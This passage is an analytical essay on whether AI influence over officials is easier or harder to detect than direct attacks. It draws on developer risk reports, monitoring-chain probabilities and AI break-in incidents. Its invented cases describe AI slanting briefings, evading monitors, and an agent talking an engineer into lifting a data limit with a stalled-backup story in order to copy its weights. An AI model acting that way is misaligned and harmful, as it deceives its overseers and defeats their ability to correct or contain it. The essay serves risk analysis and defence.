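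The reasoning is sensible, but the evidence about governments is thin. Anthropic expects Claude to behave in governments as it does elsewhere, but bases this on "a few very lightweight assessments". Looking for dangerous goals could also miss a bias that serves no goal. The Chinese hospital chatbot's tendency to favour tests over drugs may be an example. A similar bias in a ministry's AI assistant could do as much damage as a deliberate one.

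Anthropic also relies on governments adopting AI slowly and using it in limited ways. Most governments may be doing so now, but the US Department of Transportation's plan to draft safety rules with Gemini suggests that this won't last.

Anthropic's earlier confidence depended more on what its models could not do. Its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4, which often made clear errors on computer tasks that took more than tens of minutes. In one test, the model had to carry out a secret task alongside an ordinary one without getting caught. When it reasoned in writing first, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic concluded that its evidence was strongly reassuring about schemes that require long, reliable execution and concealment, but less so about one-off acts. It was least able to rule out Claude leaking the company's secrets, though this pathway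 was also the furthest from direct catastrophic harm.

The pilot's argument depends on a plan's difficulty as well as its length, so the months it takes to change a government's mind don't by themselves make influence the safer route. An escaping AI has to get a series of hard steps right, and one mistake can expose it. An AI that slants briefings loses almost nothing if nobody reads one of them, and if the slant is built into the model, it doesn't even need to remember what it wrote last week.

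Capability limits have also shifted quickly. By February 2026, Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours.

The pilot also tested Opus 4 in a simplified setting with intermittent checks, where it had to sabotage its work rarely enough to escape notice but often enough to succeed at least once. It did extremely badly when the checks resembled real monitoring, and somewhat better when the work that monitors checked was obviously different from the work they didn't. This is relevant to where steering happens, because a model could probably tell its developer's code from a ministry's policy questions.

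### From repeated attempts to a response

Anthropic's August 2026 report covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model called Model 2, which the company uses only internally. The report separates threats that people can reverse from those they can't, and internal use from external use. For most reversible threats from internal use, Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to try several times, that some attempts would occur where monitors look, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then prevent the catastrophe. If each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, the chance that the whole chain works is

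$$P = a \times s \times d \times r$$

where $a$ is the chance of repeated attempts, $s$ the chance that some fall within a monitored area, $d$ the chance of detection and $r$ the chance of an adequate response. With an invented 90% for each, the chain works about 66% of the time. Steering inside a ministry might bring $a$ close to 100%. But if $s$ is only 5%, the chain can't work more than 5% of the time, however good the monitor is.

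Anthropic does not apply this argument to external use. It considers catastrophic harm less likely from external use than from internal use, but describes the external harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It describes internal threats, including irreversible ones, as "likely to be mitigated".

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the critic thezvi doubts that the chain holds even for internal use. Developers already detect and tolerate some bad behaviour in their models, so the start of something worse might not stand out. Thezvi is also not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a model from exfiltrating itself in future, and sees no reason to presume that an escaped Model 2 would do little harm.

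The critic also asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice, given its record. The company did not discover that its models had broken into real organisations until OpenAI's incident prompted it to search old transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained a fourth break-in. The break-in happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August.

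Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious. Seven months is far too slow to stop a catastrophe, but the search was possible because internet access leaves text that software can find. Slanted advice has no such marker, so a search on this scale would require judging the advice itself.

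In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In a later document on its model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that the incidents had made it less certain of its assessment. In each incident, somebody could establish that an AI had entered a computer it shouldn't have. If an AI had instead spent months successfully steering a ministry through its advice, there might have been no incident to disclose, and so no reason to revise the rating.

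METR, the evaluation group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has reviewed several of these reports. METR (2025) reviewed the pilot, and METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report on Opus 4.6. METR recommends its review of the 11 February version, the one it originally received. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication review. These reviewers can check Anthropic's reasoning, but if Anthropic doesn't know what Claude tells officials, they can't learn it from Anthropic's report.

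### The case that influence is easier to catch

Influence usually takes time, and a slow campaign can fail even if nobody detects the AI. During a campaign that takes a year, officials may change jobs, elections may replace ministers, and the developer may retire the model for unrelated reasons. Self-exfiltration may need only one uninterrupted night. Anthropic expects most of its pathways to take at least a few days to become irreversible, which leaves little time for anything except an alarm and a fast response.

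Harm through advice also depends on human consent. An official who thinks a recommendation is bad can reject it, and so prevent the harm, without suspecting that the AI had a hidden aim. A locked server can also stop an undetected agent, but someone had to anticipate the attack and lock it, whereas a reader can object to an argument without anyone having prepared for it.

The AI then has to persuade an official who may also hear different information from lobbyists, academics, opposition politicians and other AI models. An AI that wants a rule repealed cannot easily silence the rule's supporters, and some of them are paid to find mistakes in the case for repeal.

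Biased technical advice is an old problem. Governments have long bought weapons on the advice of people who hoped to work for the manufacturers, and regulated banks with the help of bankers. This has led to expensive mistakes, but governments have also developed defences such as second opinions, declarations of interest and public inquiries. A slanted AI might be another biased adviser, whose words are easier to record than a private conversation.

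That comparison works best when the AI is one adviser among many. A weapons company's engineer advises on a narrow subject, everyone knows who pays him, and a rival company has engineers of its own. But a single model could brief the minister, help the opposition prepare its questions and summarise both for a journalist. The officials would hear three apparently independent opinions, all with the same slant. Using models from several developers helps, as long as the models don't share that slant.

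### The case that influence is harder to catch

A stolen password in an agent's files is plainly evidence of wrongdoing, but a reviewer of an AI's advice has to judge each time whether a reasonable adviser could have given it. If the reviewer objects that advice about gas pipelines left something out, the objection may lead to a dispute about pipelines rather than an investigation of the AI.

Because harmful advice triggers no alarm, fewer people are also looking for it. Companies expect break-ins, so they have security teams that work around the clock with software that alerts them. Few agencies assign anyone to check whether an AI's advice leans further in one direction than it did last year. At the rest, someone must first suspect the assistant and then find time to investigate.

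An AI's influence can also weaken the response to the harm it causes. An agent that breaks into a server doesn't impair the security team's judgement, but an assistant that has persuaded a department that it is reliable has also persuaded the people who would have to switch it off. It might use accurate figures to recommend that the department save money by ending the manual review of AI-written briefings. Even if someone later finds evidence of slanted advice, the officials may ask the assistant to interpret it. Such influence lengthens both detection time $D$ and response time $R$, and $R$ has no upper limit if nobody in charge wants to respond.

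*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme version in which no AI needs a hidden aim. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not function without human participation. As AI replaces people's work and judgement, that dependence weakens, and so does the control people have through voting and buying. Changes in one area can reinforce those in another, for example when economic power shapes politics. The result could be a practically irreversible loss of human influence.

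In much of this process, AI systems would do the work themselves rather than give advice. The process still matters for the comparison because it shows how a slow catastrophe could happen in plain view. A monitor would have no concealed act to find. People might notice the change early and discuss it for years but still fail to stop it, because a company that returned to slower human managers would lose customers to one that didn't. The intervention window closes because $R$ is too long, even if $D$ is short.

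The argument is based on incentives and describes a possibility whose rate has not been measured so far. Governments have sometimes restrained competition that harmed everyone, as they did with child labour. A slow loss of influence would give them time to do so again, but only if they acted before they depended on the same systems.

### Three cases

These arguments have different force depending on whom the AI needs to influence and what happens next. The cases below are invented.

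| Case | What the AI does | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mass steering | A chatbot with 100 million users argues against limits on autonomous AI whenever the subject comes up | Millions of voters |
| A few officials | An assistant briefs the officials who will decide whether AI agents may run the power grid without human approval | Five people |
| Permission for a later act | An agent inside an AI company persuades an engineer to lift a limit on outgoing data, then copies out its weights | One person |

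#### Mass steering

The chatbot's slant would probably be the easiest of the three to discover. Anyone with an account can ask it about AI regulation and publish the answer, and competitors would have a motive to do so. The New York Times needed only 41 questions to show how Grok's answers had shifted. To change public opinion, the chatbot would have to push in the same direction in many conversations, and that consistency would make the slant easier to detect.

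Swaying an election through a chatbot's advice also depends on persuading a great many people. Most of them hear other views, and the persuasion experiments suggest that much of a single conversation's effect will fade before they vote. A chatbot can renew the effect each time someone returns to the subject, but doing so creates another conversation that people can save and compare.

Each answer would still be defensible, since many thoughtful people oppose limits on AI. The developer could say its chatbot had merely reached the same conclusion, and critics might disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Some voters might defend a chatbot that agreed with them.

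Even so, the chatbot doesn't control everyone who could respond. A journalist, a competitor or a foreign regulator can raise the alarm without having used it. The developer can then replace the model in about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The danger is greatest when there is a fixed deadline, such as a referendum a week after the chatbot's advice becomes slanted. Otherwise, people are more likely to discover in time that a chatbot is steering many users than to discover a competent break-in by an AI that only one company's logs record.

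#### A few officials

Steering the five officials who decide about the power grid is much harder to catch. They might ask the assistant about it only twenty times, too few for a statistical test to reliably detect a moderate slant. The conversations are confidential, so no journalist can repeat them. Anthropic's chain fails at its second step because the developer may never see any of the attempts.

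Consent is also a weaker protection in this case. Five officials are easier to persuade than a country, particularly if they share an office and a boss. An assistant that learns which of them doubts the plan can focus on persuading that person, or help the other four prepare their replies. No alarm would go off, and the officials who received the advice are also the ones best placed to investigate it.

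Detection depends most on what happens after the briefings. If the officials have to publish the proposal, grid engineers can criticize its reasoning without knowing where it came from. They might point out that the plan leaves no way to restart the grid by hand. The proposal could fail for that reason alone, and nobody would learn that the assistant had left this problem out of every briefing. The assistant would then remain in use for the next decision.

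Secret or urgent decisions get no such review. If the five officials can approve autonomous control during a winter emergency, harm through advice is no longer slow, and rival advisers may hear about the decision only afterwards. Harm is least likely to be caught in time in this case. A direct attack on the same grid would at least trip or switch off some equipment, and the operators would look for the cause.

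The best protection is to keep some advisers independent of the assistant before anyone suspects a problem. At least one of them could work without AI, or with another developer's model, and write down a recommendation before reading the assistant's. This would give officials some basis for comparison, which a single briefing lacks. If the two recommendations disagree, officials have a reason to look closer, though the disagreement wouldn't prove that the assistant was steering them.

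#### Permission for a later act

An AI agent trying to copy its weights needs only one conversation to get help, so the argument that influence requires many acts doesn't apply. The agent might tell a busy engineer that a backup has stalled because of the limit on outgoing data, and make the routine request for an exception until morning.

Anthropic considers a related possibility in its February report. A model that had inserted a hidden weakness into code might give engineers a harmless explanation for anything suspicious they found. A model that had tampered with an experiment might convince researchers that the strange results were to be expected. In both cases, persuasion would make people who saw the evidence less likely to act on it.

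Copying the weights would still leave a large transfer in the network log, but the employee who sees the alert may close it because the engineer's exception now accounts for the transfer. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided, without any AI persuading them, that a real warning did not justify stopping a test run. An agent with a plausible story and a valid permission would find it easier to get a warning dismissed.

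Investigators would probably work out what happened once they looked, since they would have the conversation, the exception and the transfer, perhaps by breakfast. If the copy finished at four in the morning, that would be too late to prevent the escape, and the company could only try to find the copy before it did any harm. So this case may be easier to reconstruct than the steering of officials, but harder to stop in time because the persuasion disables the alarm and the direct action leaves only a few hours for anyone to reconsider.

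A company can protect itself more easily here than an agency can against slanted briefings, because it knows in advance which permissions are dangerous. It can require a second employee to approve any exception to the limit on outgoing data. That employee should not have discussed the request with the agent, and should confirm with the backup team that a backup has stalled.
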